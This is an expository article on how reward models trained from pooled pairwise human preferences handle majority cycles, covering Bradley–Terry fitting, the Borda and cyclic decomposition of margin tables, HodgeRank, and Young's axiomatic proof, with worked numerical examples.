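# Turning pooled pairwise preferences into a ranking: what happens to cycles in reward modelling

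## From pairwise choices to one score per response

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any response a single score. The language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. The method relies on people finding it far easier to recognise acceptable behaviour than to write down what makes it acceptable, a point made in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). Developers still use such judgements. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, lists preference data among the text used during reinforcement learning.

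A reward model gives each response a single score, even though the people who compare responses disagree with one another. Fitting the model is therefore also a way of holding a vote. Social choice theorists, who study mathematically how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, have known since the eighteenth century that majority votes between pairs can form a cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so turning these votes into scores removes it. This is easy to miss because it happens inside a training objective that looks like ordinary statistical estimation.

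### Collecting and pooling the choices

A basic record consists of a prompt, two responses and an annotator's choice between them. Voting theorists would call the annotator a voter and the responses candidates or alternatives. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI collected and used such comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, which a pretrained model learned to imitate. Contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives six pairs for four responses and thirty-six for nine. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used its output as the reward for further training of the language model.

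An annotator who ranks nine responses supplies thirty-six pairwise choices that are always consistent with each other, even if the annotator's underlying opinions are not. If the annotator judges pairs one at a time instead, the choices can form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Many interfaces also ask how much better the chosen response is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie option. Lambert notes that teams commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. He also warns that a win means only that the annotator preferred one response to the other, and both may be wrong.

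The simplest way to pool the judgements is to keep each one as a separate record. If two of three annotators prefer A to B, the data then contain two wins for A and one for B. Published datasets often filter or combine the judgements first. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators for NVIDIA. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed best, discarded the pair if even those differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged and rounded them. They released pairs that scored zero but did not train the reward model on them. These steps remove some of the disagreement before training. Halpern and colleagues report that many deployments go further and keep only the majority's choice for each pair.

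HelpSteer3 also has only two responses per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three, so no single prompt can show one. Any cycle has to run across prompts, through kinds of response that the reward model treats as alike. Preference data differ from an election in other ways too. In the textbook election, every voter ranks the same short list. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that in RLHF each annotator sees a small subset of an unlimited supply of responses, each response reaches only a few annotators, and the reward has to apply to responses that nobody has compared. The full table of votes is an idealisation, but it is the right place to start because any problem found there can occur even with perfect data.

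### Margins, Borda scores and the majority cycle

Suppose every annotator has compared every pair of responses to a single prompt. The margin of one response over another is the number of annotators who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. The table of margins for all pairs is called the weighted tournament.

Suppose three equal-sized groups of annotators rank three responses from best to worst. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. With one annotator in each group, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Each row of the table shows one response's margins against the others.

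| | against A | against B | against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | – | +1 | 0 |
| C | +1 | −1 | – | 0 |

The last column gives the sum of each row, which is the net form of the Borda score, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. In the more familiar form, each annotator gives a response one point for every response ranked below it. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) shows that with *n* annotators and *q* responses, the net score is twice the points minus *n*(*q* − 1). Here every response gets three points, so its net score is 2 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 0. Both forms rank the responses identically. The net form is handier because the scores always sum to zero, and because margins and scores add when two groups of annotators merge.

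A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response by majority. The example has none, since each response loses once. Instead, it has a majority cycle, also called a Condorcet cycle after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the paradox in 1785. Every annotator's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when their choices are pooled.

The cycle does not require groups of equal size. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which uses the same paradox to compare training methods, shows that the cycle persists as long as each group holds less than half of the annotators. With shares of 45, 30 and 25 per cent, A beats B with 70 per cent of the votes, B beats C with 75, and C beats A with 55. Annotators who each rank the responses consistently can together produce almost any table of pairwise margins. *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions* (2024)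 notes one restriction, which is that the margins are either all even or all odd when everyone decides every pair. By Debord's 1987 theorem, cited in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025), every weighted tournament that meets this restriction comes from some set of complete rankings.

The table leaves out some information, such as whether a margin of 2 came from two votes to none or four to two. Yet Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, observe that the Borda count and many rules built around the Condorcet winner need only the margins. Rules that depend on first-place rankings, such as plurality voting, need more information.

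### The Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model needs a bridge from scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If responses *i* and *j* have rewards *r<sub>i</sub>* and *r<sub>j</sub>*, the chance that an annotator prefers *i* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

The chance of preferring *i* to *j* depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give an even chance, a gap of log 2 (about 0.69) gives two chances in three, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. The gap equals the log-odds of the choice, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of preferring *i* and the chance of preferring *j*.

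Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The loss for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula assigns to it, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss and a confident right one almost none. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took a language model with 6 billion parameters, removed its last layer and had it output one number for a prompt and response. Since adding a constant to every reward changes no prediction, they shifted the rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

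The language model is then trained to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the original probability of each response by *e*<sup>*βr*</sup> and rescales, where *r* is the response's score and *β* sets how strongly training favours higher scores. At *β* = 10, a score gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by about 148. Small differences in score can therefore change the model's behaviour a lot, so it matters where they come from.

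To reproduce the majority cycle, A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A, which is impossible if each response has a single score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) express this numerically in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. The reward differences around the cycle always sum to zero, but two-to-one majorities require each difference to be log 2, which would make the sum about 2.08.

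If each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting rewards in the three-group example are all equal, like the Borda scores. The model therefore predicts an even split for every pair, although the annotators split two to one on each. Three annotators who tossed coins would on average lead to the same rewards, so nobody could tell a firm cycle from indifference by looking at the scores alone.

### Three questions about consistency

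"The preferences are cyclic" can mean that individual annotators are inconsistent, that the pooled table contains a majority cycle, or that the pooled table has a cyclic component, meaning a part that differences between scores cannot account for. These are separate questions, so the phrase does not necessarily mean that the annotators are unreliable.

Individuals are inconsistent to some degree. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and can be intransitive on complex questions, meaning that one person's preferences form a cycle. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measures the drift. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9 per cent where they had first called a response much better and 58.6 per cent where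 they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the result is plausible. The annotators who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, though on different tasks.

These test–retest figures measure noise and are not evidence of a cycle. Suppose a person picks the better of two responses with probability 0.8, independently each time. They will make the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes this kind of inconsistency, and a single score per response can fully describe it. To find circular preferences in one person, an experimenter has to ask about all three pairs in a set of three responses.

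Majority cycles in the pooled table, by contrast, can arise even when every individual is consistent, as the three groups show. How common they are depends heavily on the electorate. Ding and colleagues counted the elections without a Condorcet winner in several databases. They found one among 364 political elections, which averaged some 45,000 voters, and 6,050 among 22,477 polls from an online voting service, which averaged 27 voters and nearly ten candidates. Ties can also leave a small poll without a Condorcet winner, so the second figure overstates the number of cycles. But the handful of people who judge a typical pair in a preference dataset are closer in number to the voters in the online polls than to those in the political elections, so the rarity of cycles in large electorates may not carry over to preference data.

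The cyclic component is much harder to avoid than a majority cycle. A single annotator who ranks A over B over C produces three margins of 1: A over B, B over C, and A over C. Scores that reproduce the first two margins must put A one point above B and B one point above C. That puts A two points above C, but the actual margin is 1. This mismatch is a cyclic component, even though the annotator's ranking is consistent. Adding annotators who agree makes it larger, while a little disagreement of the right kind can remove it.

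| Annotators | Margins A–B, B–C, A–C | Inconsistent individuals? | Majority cycle? | Cyclic component? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, ranking ABC, BCA, CAB | +1, +1, −1 | no | yes | yes |
| One, ranking ABC | +1, +1, +1 | no | no | yes |
| Four, ranking ABC, ABC, BAC, ACB | +2, +2, +4 | no | no | no |
| Two, each going round in a circle, in opposite directions | 0, 0, 0 | yes | no | no |

A majority cycle always implies a cyclic component, because three positive margins around a cycle cannot sum to zero. This is the only inference that holds between the columns.

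Whether a dataset has a cyclic component also depends on the scale used to measure preferences. Dong and colleagues define a "cycle sum" in log-odds and distinguish it from a Condorcet cycle. Suppose that A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and that 100 annotators choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. They split about 73 to 27 on A against B and on B against C, and 88 to 12 on A against C. The log-odds for the first two pairs add up exactly to the log-odds for A against C, but the vote margins of 46 and 46 add up to 92, while the margin for A against C is 76. A dataset that a reward model fits perfectly can therefore have a cyclic component in its margins, so a report of a cyclic component means little unless its author gives the scale.

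### The order of work

To turn pooled choices into a ranking and see what information is lost, an analyst first tabulates the comparisons and splits the table into a part that scores can explain and a part made of cycles, which a ranking cannot represent. The analyst then chooses an aggregation rule, which may use the cyclic part or ignore it, and fits a reward model, which amounts to such a rule even if nobody chose it deliberately. After fitting the model, the analyst tests whether the cycles exceed what chance would produce and judges whether those that remain are error or information. If they matter, the analyst switches to a preference model that can represent them.

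## Splitting the comparison table into scores and cycles

When annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, a few lines of arithmetic split the table of margins into a score component and a cyclic component. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Five people rank three colours, which can stand for any three responses to one prompt. From first to last, two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green.

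All five people prefer red to green, so red's margin over green is 5. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, which gives it a margin of 1 over each.

| | against red | against green | against blue | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | +5 | −1 | 4 |
| Green | −5 | – | −1 | −6 |
| Blue | +1 | +1 | – | 2 |

Maura-Rivero and colleagues count pairwise wins instead and get 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green. Doubling each count and subtracting 10 gives the net scores in the last column.

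### Computing the split

Dividing each Borda score by the number of responses, here three, gives 4/3 for red, −2 for green and 2/3 for blue. The difference between two responses' values is the score component of their margin. Subtracting it from the actual margin leaves the cyclic component.

| Pair | Margin | Score component | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 5 | 10/3 | 5/3 |
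| Green over blue | −1 | −8/3 | 5/3 |
| Blue over red | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |

The remainder is a preference for red over green, green over blue, and blue over red, by 5/3 votes in each case. Each colour gains 5/3 against one of the others and loses 5/3 against the other, so this cyclic component adds nothing to any colour's Borda score.

For *m* responses, write *y<sub>ij</sub>* for the margin of response *i* over response *j*, and *b<sub>i</sub>* for the Borda score of *i*. The split is

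$$y_{ij} = \frac{b_i - b_j}{m} + c_{ij}, \qquad \text{where } \sum_j c_{ij} = 0 \text{ for every } i.$$

Dividing by *m* makes the cyclic rows sum to zero. If the scores *s<sub>i</sub>* add up to zero, the differences *s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>* along row *i* add up to *m* times *s<sub>i</sub>*. This sum must equal *b<sub>i</sub>*, so *s<sub>i</sub>* must be *b<sub>i</sub>*/*m*.

In the colour example, the split changes the winner. Blue beats both rivals, so it is the Condorcet winner, and the majority votes rank the colours blue, red, green, with no cycle. In the score component, however, red leads blue by 2/3. Dropping the cyclic component therefore puts red first, and checking the majority votes for cycles beforehand would not have revealed this change. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that standard reward training also favours red here, for reasons derived in the section on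 Bradley–Terry fitting. They find this counterintuitive because three of the five people like blue best.

The squared margins add up to 25 + 1 + 1 = 27, and the squares of the cyclic component add up to 3 × 25/9, or about 8.3. The cyclic component therefore accounts for 31 per cent of the sum of the squared margins.

### Why there is only one split

That percentage would mean little if another method could divide the same margins differently. To see that none can, take any table made of score differences and any table whose rows sum to zero, multiply them pair by pair, and add the products. Each score ends up multiplying a whole row of the cyclic table, so everything vanishes:

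$$\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)\,c_{ij} = \sum_i s_i \sum_j c_{ij} = 0.$$

The margins can be split into scores and cycles in only one way. A table of score differences and a table whose rows each sum to zero are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their matching entries sum to zero. If there were two splits, the difference between their score components would be both kinds of table. It would then be orthogonal to itself, so its squared entries would sum to zero, and the two splits would be identical.

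Orthogonality means that the two components' sums of squares add up to the sum of the squared margins, as in Pythagoras's theorem. It also makes the score component the best fit to the margins that any scores can give, measured by the sum of squared errors.

The mathematics is older than its use in voting. Zwicker (2018), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, traces it to algebraic topology, which uses algebra to study shapes. He notes that it also underlies Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, where an engineer separates the current in a network into loops and flows between sources and sinks. H. P. Young first applied it to voters' preferences in 1974, in a proof about the Borda count that the next section covers.

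A table for *m* responses has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 margins, one for each pair. Scores account for *m* − 1 dimensions, because adding a constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged. Cycles account for the remaining (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/2. A table for three responses has two dimensions for scores and one for cycles, and a table for four has three of each. For nine responses, the largest set that OpenAI's contractors ranked for InstructGPT, there are 8 dimensions for scores and 28 for cycles.

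Those counts show how much room there is for cycles, but real margins may not use all of it. Even a perfectly consistent annotator's margins have a cyclic part. If one person ranks *m* responses without ties, the formula gives a cyclic share of (*m* − 2)/(3*m*) of the squared margins. This share is 11 per cent for three responses and 26 per cent for nine, and it approaches one third for long rankings. A cyclic share of a quarter therefore doesn't, by itself, show that anyone's preferences are cyclic.

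With more than three responses, the cyclic component is no longer a single number. Zwicker gives an example in which 28 voters rank four candidates, with ties allowed. Sixteen voters put A first, B and C tied for second, and D last. Eight put B first, C second, and A and D tied for last. The other four put B and C tied for first, then D, then A. The Borda scores are 20 for A, 32 for B, 16 for C and −68 for D, and dividing by four gives 5, 8, 4 and −17.

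| Pair | Margin | Score component | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | −3 | 7 |
| A over C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| A over D | 12 | 22 | −10 |
| B over C | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| B over D | 28 | 25 | 3 |
| C over D | 28 | 21 | 7 |

Zwicker writes the last column as three overlapping cycles: one of strength 7 through A, B and D, one of strength 4 through B, C and D, and one of strength 3 through A, C and D. The column's entries can also be calculated from the triangles in the table. The margins add up to 4 + 8 − 4 = 8 going round A, B and C, and to 4 + 28 − 12 = 20 going round A, B and D. The cyclic component for A over B is the sum of these totals divided by the number of candidates, (8 + 20)/4 = 7. The same method works for any pair in a full table, with one triangle for each possible third candidate.

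Here A beats every other candidate, but B has the highest Borda score. The cyclic component accounts for only 13 per cent of the squared margins, much less than in the colour example, yet dropping it still changes the winner from A to B. An analyst has to check each pair to find out whether a ranking depends on the cycles. Dropping the cyclic component reverses the order of two responses when it is larger than an opposing score difference, as it is for A and B, where the cyclic component is 7 and the score difference is 3.

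### How consistent rankings hide a cycle

Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, used the split to argue that the cycle is already there in each individual ranking, even though majority cycles appear only when people pool their rankings.

A single person who ranks A above B above C produces margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C, and −1 for C over A. Zwicker calls the sum of these margins, here 1, the spin. The cyclic component of each margin is a third of the spin, or 1/3, which leaves score components of 2/3 for A over B, 2/3 for B over C, and −4/3 for C over A. Zwicker describes the vote as a cycle hidden by a mask, because the −4/3 outweighs the cyclic 1/3 and the ranking shows no cycle.

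Three responses can be ranked in six ways. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each have a spin of 1, and their reversals each have a spin of −1. When people pool their votes, their margins add, so their scores and spins add too. A group's spin is therefore the number of people with one of the first three rankings minus the number with one of the reversals. Whether the pooled votes contain a cycle depends on how much the scores cancel compared with how much the spins cancel.

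In the colour example, red-green-blue and blue-red-green belong to the same family of three, so each of the five people contributes a spin of 1. The total of 5 is the largest five people can produce, and a third of it is the 5/3 found earlier. But the scores partly cancel. Blue loses 4 points from the two people who rank it last and gains 6 from the three who rank it first, which leaves it with 2.

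Three times the margin of one option over the next around the triangle equals the spin plus the first option's Borda score minus the second's. A majority cycle therefore appears exactly when the spin exceeds the largest Borda lead that runs against it. Zwicker proves a general version of this condition for rankings without ties. In the colour example, a cycle from red to green to blue and back to red would run against two Borda leads, blue's 8 points over green and red's 2 points over blue. A spin of 5 exceeds red's lead over blue but not blue's lead over green, so there is no majority cycle, but blue wins the majority votes against both other colours while red has the highest Borda score.

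If two more people join, both ranking green, blue, red, the spin rises to 7 and the Borda scores become 0 for red, −2 for green and 2 for blue. The largest opposing lead is now 4, which is less than the spin, so there is a majority cycle: red beats green by 3, green beats blue by 1, and blue beats red by 3. The cyclic component carries 86 per cent of the squared margins. The newcomers are as consistent as the first five people, and their votes produced the cycle mainly by reducing the score differences that had outweighed the spin.

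Pooling can also remove a cyclic component. Four annotators who rank ABC, ABC, BAC and ACB have spins of 1, 1, −1 and −1. These sum to zero, so the annotators' pooled margins in the previous section fitted a set of scores exactly.

Zwicker's argument explains where majority cycles come from. The cyclic component of 1/3 in a single ranking comes from the mismatch in the previous section, where scores put A two points above C but the ranking counts only one vote. If the annotator could report a preference of strength 2 for A over C, the cyclic component would disappear without any change in opinion, so we can infer little about the annotator's psychology from the 1/3. Cyclic components produce a collective cycle only when the right mixture of rankings is pooled.

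### Missing and uneven comparisons

Preference datasets seldom fill the whole table. Some pairs get many judgements and others none, so a response can get a high net score merely by being compared with weak responses. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2011) extended the split to such data with a method they call HodgeRank, after Hodge theory, a branch of geometry and topology.

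The method treats responses as points and joins two of them with a line if anyone has compared them. Each line carries two numbers: *w<sub>ij</sub>*, the number of comparisons, and *ȳ<sub>ij</sub>*, the average preference for *i* over *j*. With simple choices, the average preference is the share of annotators who chose *i* minus the share who chose *j*. HodgeRank then looks for the scores that minimise the weighted squared error over the joined pairs:

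$$\sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j - \bar{y}_{ij})^2.$$

At the minimum, every response *i* satisfies

$$\sum_j w_{ij}(s_i - s_j) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\bar{y}_{ij}.$$

The right-hand side is the wins of *i* minus its losses. The left-hand side is the difference the scores predict, given the opponents *i* met. Finding the scores means solving one linear equation per response, which is quick. If all pairs have the same number of comparisons, the solution ranks the responses by Borda score, so HodgeRank generalises the Borda count to incomplete data. If the graph has separate pieces, as it does when each prompt has its own responses, the equations fix the scores only within each piece.

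Suppose the five people in the colour example never compared green with blue. Red then has 4 more wins than losses, blue has 1 more, and green has 5 fewer, so a simple tally ranks red first. But the average preference is 1 for red over green and 0.2 for blue over red. HodgeRank reproduces both exactly by scoring blue 0.2 above red and red 1 above green, so it ranks blue first. Red led the tally because of its wins over green, which was never compared with blue.

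The perfect fit doesn't show that these people's pooled preferences are free of cycles, because a cycle could only have appeared if the third pair had also been compared. In a connected graph with *m* responses and *e* compared pairs, the cyclic part has *e* − *m* + 1 dimensions, which here is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0.

When there is a loop and some pairs have more comparisons than others, least squares puts most of the misfit on the pairs with the fewest comparisons. In a single loop, a pair compared once has five times as much error per comparison as a pair compared five times.

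### Local cycles and long cycles

When some pairs of responses are never compared, the table can also contain long cycles that no triangle of compared responses reveals. Jiang and colleagues call these the harmonic part of the margins. They divide the margins into three mutually orthogonal parts: the harmonic part, the gradient, which is their name for the score component, and the curl, which consists of local cycles that triangles can reveal.

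| Part | Small example | Sum of the margins around the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A over B by 1, B over C by 1, A over C by 2 | 0 |
| Local cycle | A over B, B over C and C over A, each by 1 | 3 |
| Long cycle | A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, each by 1; no other comparisons | 4 |

In the last example nobody has compared A with C or B with D, so there are no triangles. If annotators compare A with C and prefer A by some margin *x*, the ring divides into two triangles. The margins around A, B and C add up to 2 − *x*, and those around A, C and D add up to 2 + *x*. These totals sum to 4, so at least one triangle must be inconsistent whatever the value of *x*. The new comparison has turned the long cycle into local ones. In a full table every inconsistency shows up in some triangle, so the harmonic part is always zero.

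Jiang and colleagues suggest that if local cycles dominate, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable, but the broad ranking may still hold. They give the example of gourmets who cannot agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. If long cycles dominate, they suggest, the ranking as a whole is also unreliable. This is a rule of thumb, since three responses with very different scores can also form an inconsistent triangle. Distinguishing the two kinds of cycle takes a lot of computation on large datasets, because the number of triangles grows with the cube of the number of items, but very little for the handful of responses to one prompt.

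They also propose the size of everything outside the gradient as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. A small remainder means that scores explain most of the data, and a large one means that no ranking describes the data well. They stress that a large remainder may be a real feature of the preferences rather than noise. However, the overall share is a rather crude measure of reliability. In Zwicker's four-candidate example, the cyclic share is only 13 per cent, but the Borda scores don't put the majority winner first. A single ranking of nine responses has a cyclic share of 26 per cent, yet the Borda scores reproduce it perfectly.

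### What the method found in real data

Jiang and colleagues tried HodgeRank on data about currencies, films and university websites. These datasets cover a wide range of behaviour, though none contains judgements about language-model responses.

The currency data are a pure gradient, meaning that one price per currency explains the entire table. The data are the exchange rates among seven currencies on 6 November 2007, converted to logarithms so that making two exchanges in a row corresponds to adding two numbers. A cycle in this table would let a trader profit by exchanging currencies around it. The 21 pairs leave 15 dimensions for cycles, and the data had no component in any of them beyond the computer's rounding error.

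For films, they used ratings that Netflix had released for a prediction contest. They picked six films whose average ratings had drifted up or down over 74 months, and compared two films only when the same customer had rated both in the same month, to reduce the effect of the drift. The cyclic component's share of the squared preferences varied almost fourfold with the choice of scale alone. It was 0.30 per cent when they recorded only which film the customer rated higher, 0.77 per cent when they averaged the differences in stars, and 1.15 per cent when they used the logarithms of the ratios.

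All three figures are tiny. One person's strict ranking of six films would have a cyclic share of 22 per cent, so the cyclic components of individual customers' preferences must have cancelled almost completely in the pooling. This fits Zwicker's account, in which pooling can cancel spins as easily as scores.

Jiang and colleagues judged individual pairs by computing a "relative curl", the total around a triangle divided by three times the score difference of one of its pairs. For red and blue in the full colour example, its size is 5/3 divided by 2/3, or 2.5. It is below 1 for the other two pairs, and red and blue are the only pair whose order changes when the cyclic component is removed. Among the films, only two relative curls exceeded 1 in size, at 3.6 and 4.1. Both involved *Witness* and *October Sky*, whose order also varied between ranking methods.

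The researchers conclude that nobody should trust the order of those two films. That seems right, but because the films are nearly tied rather than because the cycle is strong. With simple win-or-lose comparisons, their scores differ by 0.004, while the scores of all six films span 0.39. Even a weak cycle looks large next to such a small gap. The version with the lowest cyclic share also wasn't the one that best matched outside opinion. Compared with an independent ranking based on film reviews, the win-or-lose version orders 3 of the 15 pairs differently, the star-difference version 2, and a plain average of all ratings 4. With only six films, these differences are too small to favour any method.

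The websites belonged to 107 British universities, and the researchers compared rankings based on the links among them with official ratings of the universities' research. HodgeRank applied to single links disagreed with the official ratings on 13.6 per cent of pairs, the worst result of the eight link-based rankings they tried. Counting incoming links disagreed on 9.9 per cent of pairs, and PageRank on 9.7 per cent. PageRank is Google's method of ranking pages by how likely a random surfer is to end up on them. When the researchers applied HodgeRank to chains of four links, its disagreement with the ratings also fell to 9.7 per cent, and its ranking differed from PageRank's on only 0.05 per cent of pairs.

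## When fairness axioms force a rule to ignore cycles

Removing the cyclic component can change the winner, as it does in the colour example, so an analyst who removes it should have a reason. The best-known reason is a theorem that a rule must ignore the cyclic component if it treats all responses alike and handles merged groups of annotators consistently. The theorem builds on a 1974 paper in which H. P. Young characterized the Borda count by finding a short list of properties, or axioms, that only the Borda count satisfies.

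### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to rules that use only the table of margins and return either a set of winners or a single ranking, which may contain ties. It assumes two axioms, neutrality and reinforcement.

Neutrality means that renaming the responses changes only the names in the result. So if swapping two responses leaves the whole table unchanged, they must tie.

Reinforcement is an axiom about merging two separate groups of annotators who have judged the same responses. If the rule returns winners and the two groups share some, the merged group's winners must be exactly the shared ones. If the rule returns a ranking, the axiom applies to each pair of responses. When the rule ranks A at least as high as B for both groups, it must do the same for the merged group. If it also ranks A strictly higher for at least one group, it must rank A strictly higher for the merged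 group.

The proof relies mainly on two consequences of reinforcement. Adding a group whose result is a complete tie doesn't change another group's result, because a complete tie is compatible with any result. Counting every annotator twice doesn't change the result either, because a group and its copy have the same result.

Under these two axioms, any two tables with the same Borda scores must produce the same result. The cyclic component adds nothing to any Borda score, so it cannot affect the result.

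### The proof

A pure three-cycle is a table in which *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *x* by equal margins, while every other pair ties. Annotators with ordinary rankings can produce one however many other responses there are. Suppose one annotator ranks *x* first, *y* second and the rest below them, while another ranks the rest first, in the opposite order, followed by *x* and then *y*. Their choices cancel on every pair except *x* and *y*, where *x* leads by 2. Four more annotators, two for each pair, can give *y* the same lead over *z* and *z* the same lead over *x*.

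1. Rename *x* as *y*, *y* as *z* and *z* as *x*. The table stays the same, so the result must too. If *x* ranked above *y*, the renaming would also put *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*, which is impossible in a ranking. The three members of the cycle therefore tie. Swapping any two responses outside the cycle also leaves the table unchanged, so the outsiders tie with one another. The members may still rank above the outsiders, below them or level with them.

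2. Swap *x* and *y*. This reverses the cycle. By neutrality, the result for the reversed cycle is the original result with *x* and *y* swapped, but they tie, so the swap makes no difference. The cycle and its reverse have the same result.

3. Merge a group that forms the cycle with a group that forms its reverse. By reinforcement, the merged group has the result that both groups share. But all its margins are zero, and since every renaming leaves an all-zero table unchanged, neutrality makes the result a complete tie. The cycle by itself must therefore also be a complete tie.

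4. Take any table with zero Borda scores and choose one response, *z*. For every pair *i* and *j* that does not include *z*, add a cycle from *i* to *j* to *z* and back to *i*, with a strength equal to the margin of *i* over *j*. A negative strength means that the cycle runs backwards. The cycles together reproduce every margin between responses other than *z*. They also reproduce the margins against *z*, because each row must sum to zero. The table is thus a sum of three-cycles, and since each of them is a complete tie, so is the table.

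5. If two tables have the same Borda scores, subtracting one from the other leaves a table with zero Borda scores. Adding that table to the first gives the second, and adding a complete tie changes nothing, so both tables have the same result.

Strict rankings give margins that are all even or all odd, so real annotators could produce some of these tables only if the margins were doubled, which changes no result. Zwicker's four-candidate example illustrates the fourth step. He found three cycles in it, all passing through D, and their strengths are the cyclic margins between the other candidates.

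Bubboloni and Gori (2022), in *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule*, start instead with cycles that pass through every response. Because no response is left out, rotating the names is enough to force a complete tie. They then build the shorter cycles from the longer ones. With four responses, for example, three four-response cycles add up to twice the cycle through *x*, *y* and *z*, because the margins involving the fourth response cancel.

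### What the theorem does to the colour example

If we count each of the five people in the colour example three times, the split has no fractions. The margins for these fifteen people are 15 for red over green, 3 for blue over red and 3 for blue over green. Merging the following two groups gives the same margins.

| Group | Red over green | Green over blue | Blue over red | Majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
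| Ten annotators: five rank red, blue, green; four rank blue, red, green; one ranks red, green, blue | 10 | −8 | −2 | Red beats both |
| Fifteen annotators: five each rank red, green, blue; green, blue, red; and blue, red, green | 5 | 5 | 5 | Cycle |
| All twenty-five | 15 | −3 | 3 | Blue beats both |

The ten annotators' margins are three times the score component, and the fifteen annotators' margins are three times the cyclic component. The first step of the proof shows that the fifteen must produce a complete tie, so adding them to the ten cannot change the result. The Borda count and majority voting both put red first for the ten. Any rule that also puts red first for the ten and satisfies the axioms must keep red first for all twenty-five, even though 14 of them prefer blue to red and 14 prefer blue to green.

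A neutral rule that always elects the Condorcet winner violates reinforcement here, since it picks red for the ten annotators and blue for the twenty-five. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, prove that no rule for choosing winners among three or more candidates can satisfy both Condorcet's principle and reinforcement. In a cycle, some rival beats whichever candidate the rule picks. They add a second group in which the chosen candidate is the Condorcet winner but beats that rival so narrowly that the rival can win when the groups merge.

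### Three rules remain

The theorem does not specify how a rule uses the Borda scores, but the same axioms determine this. If A and B have equal Borda scores in a table, swapping them leaves the scores unchanged. The result depends only on the scores, so A and B tie. Now take two tables in which A leads B by the same number of points. In the difference between the tables, A and B have equal scores and so tie, which means they must be in the same order in both tables. The order of A and B therefore depends only on the gap between their scores. Copying groups shows that the size of a positive gap makes no difference, and swapping A and B shows that a negative gap gives the opposite order.

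This leaves three ways to rank the responses: from the highest Borda score to the lowest, from the lowest to the highest, or all level. Bubboloni and Gori prove the corresponding result for rules that return winners. They build any table of score differences by adding simpler tables in which a few responses beat all the others equally. The table for the ten annotators above is the sum of two such tables. In the first, red beats blue and green by 2, and in the second, red and blue each beat green by 8. A rule that picks the obvious winners chooses red in the first table and both red and blue in the second. Only red wins in both, so reinforcement makes it the winner of the combined table.

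Another axiom is needed to exclude the reversed rule and the rule under which everything always ties. Young used faithfulness, which requires the result for a single annotator to match that annotator's own preferences. If the annotator ranks A, B, C, then a rule that picks a winner must pick A, and a rule that produces a ranking must produce A, B, C. Bubboloni and Gori show that a much weaker condition is enough. The rule only has to give the Borda result, and not the reversed result or a complete tie, on at least one table.

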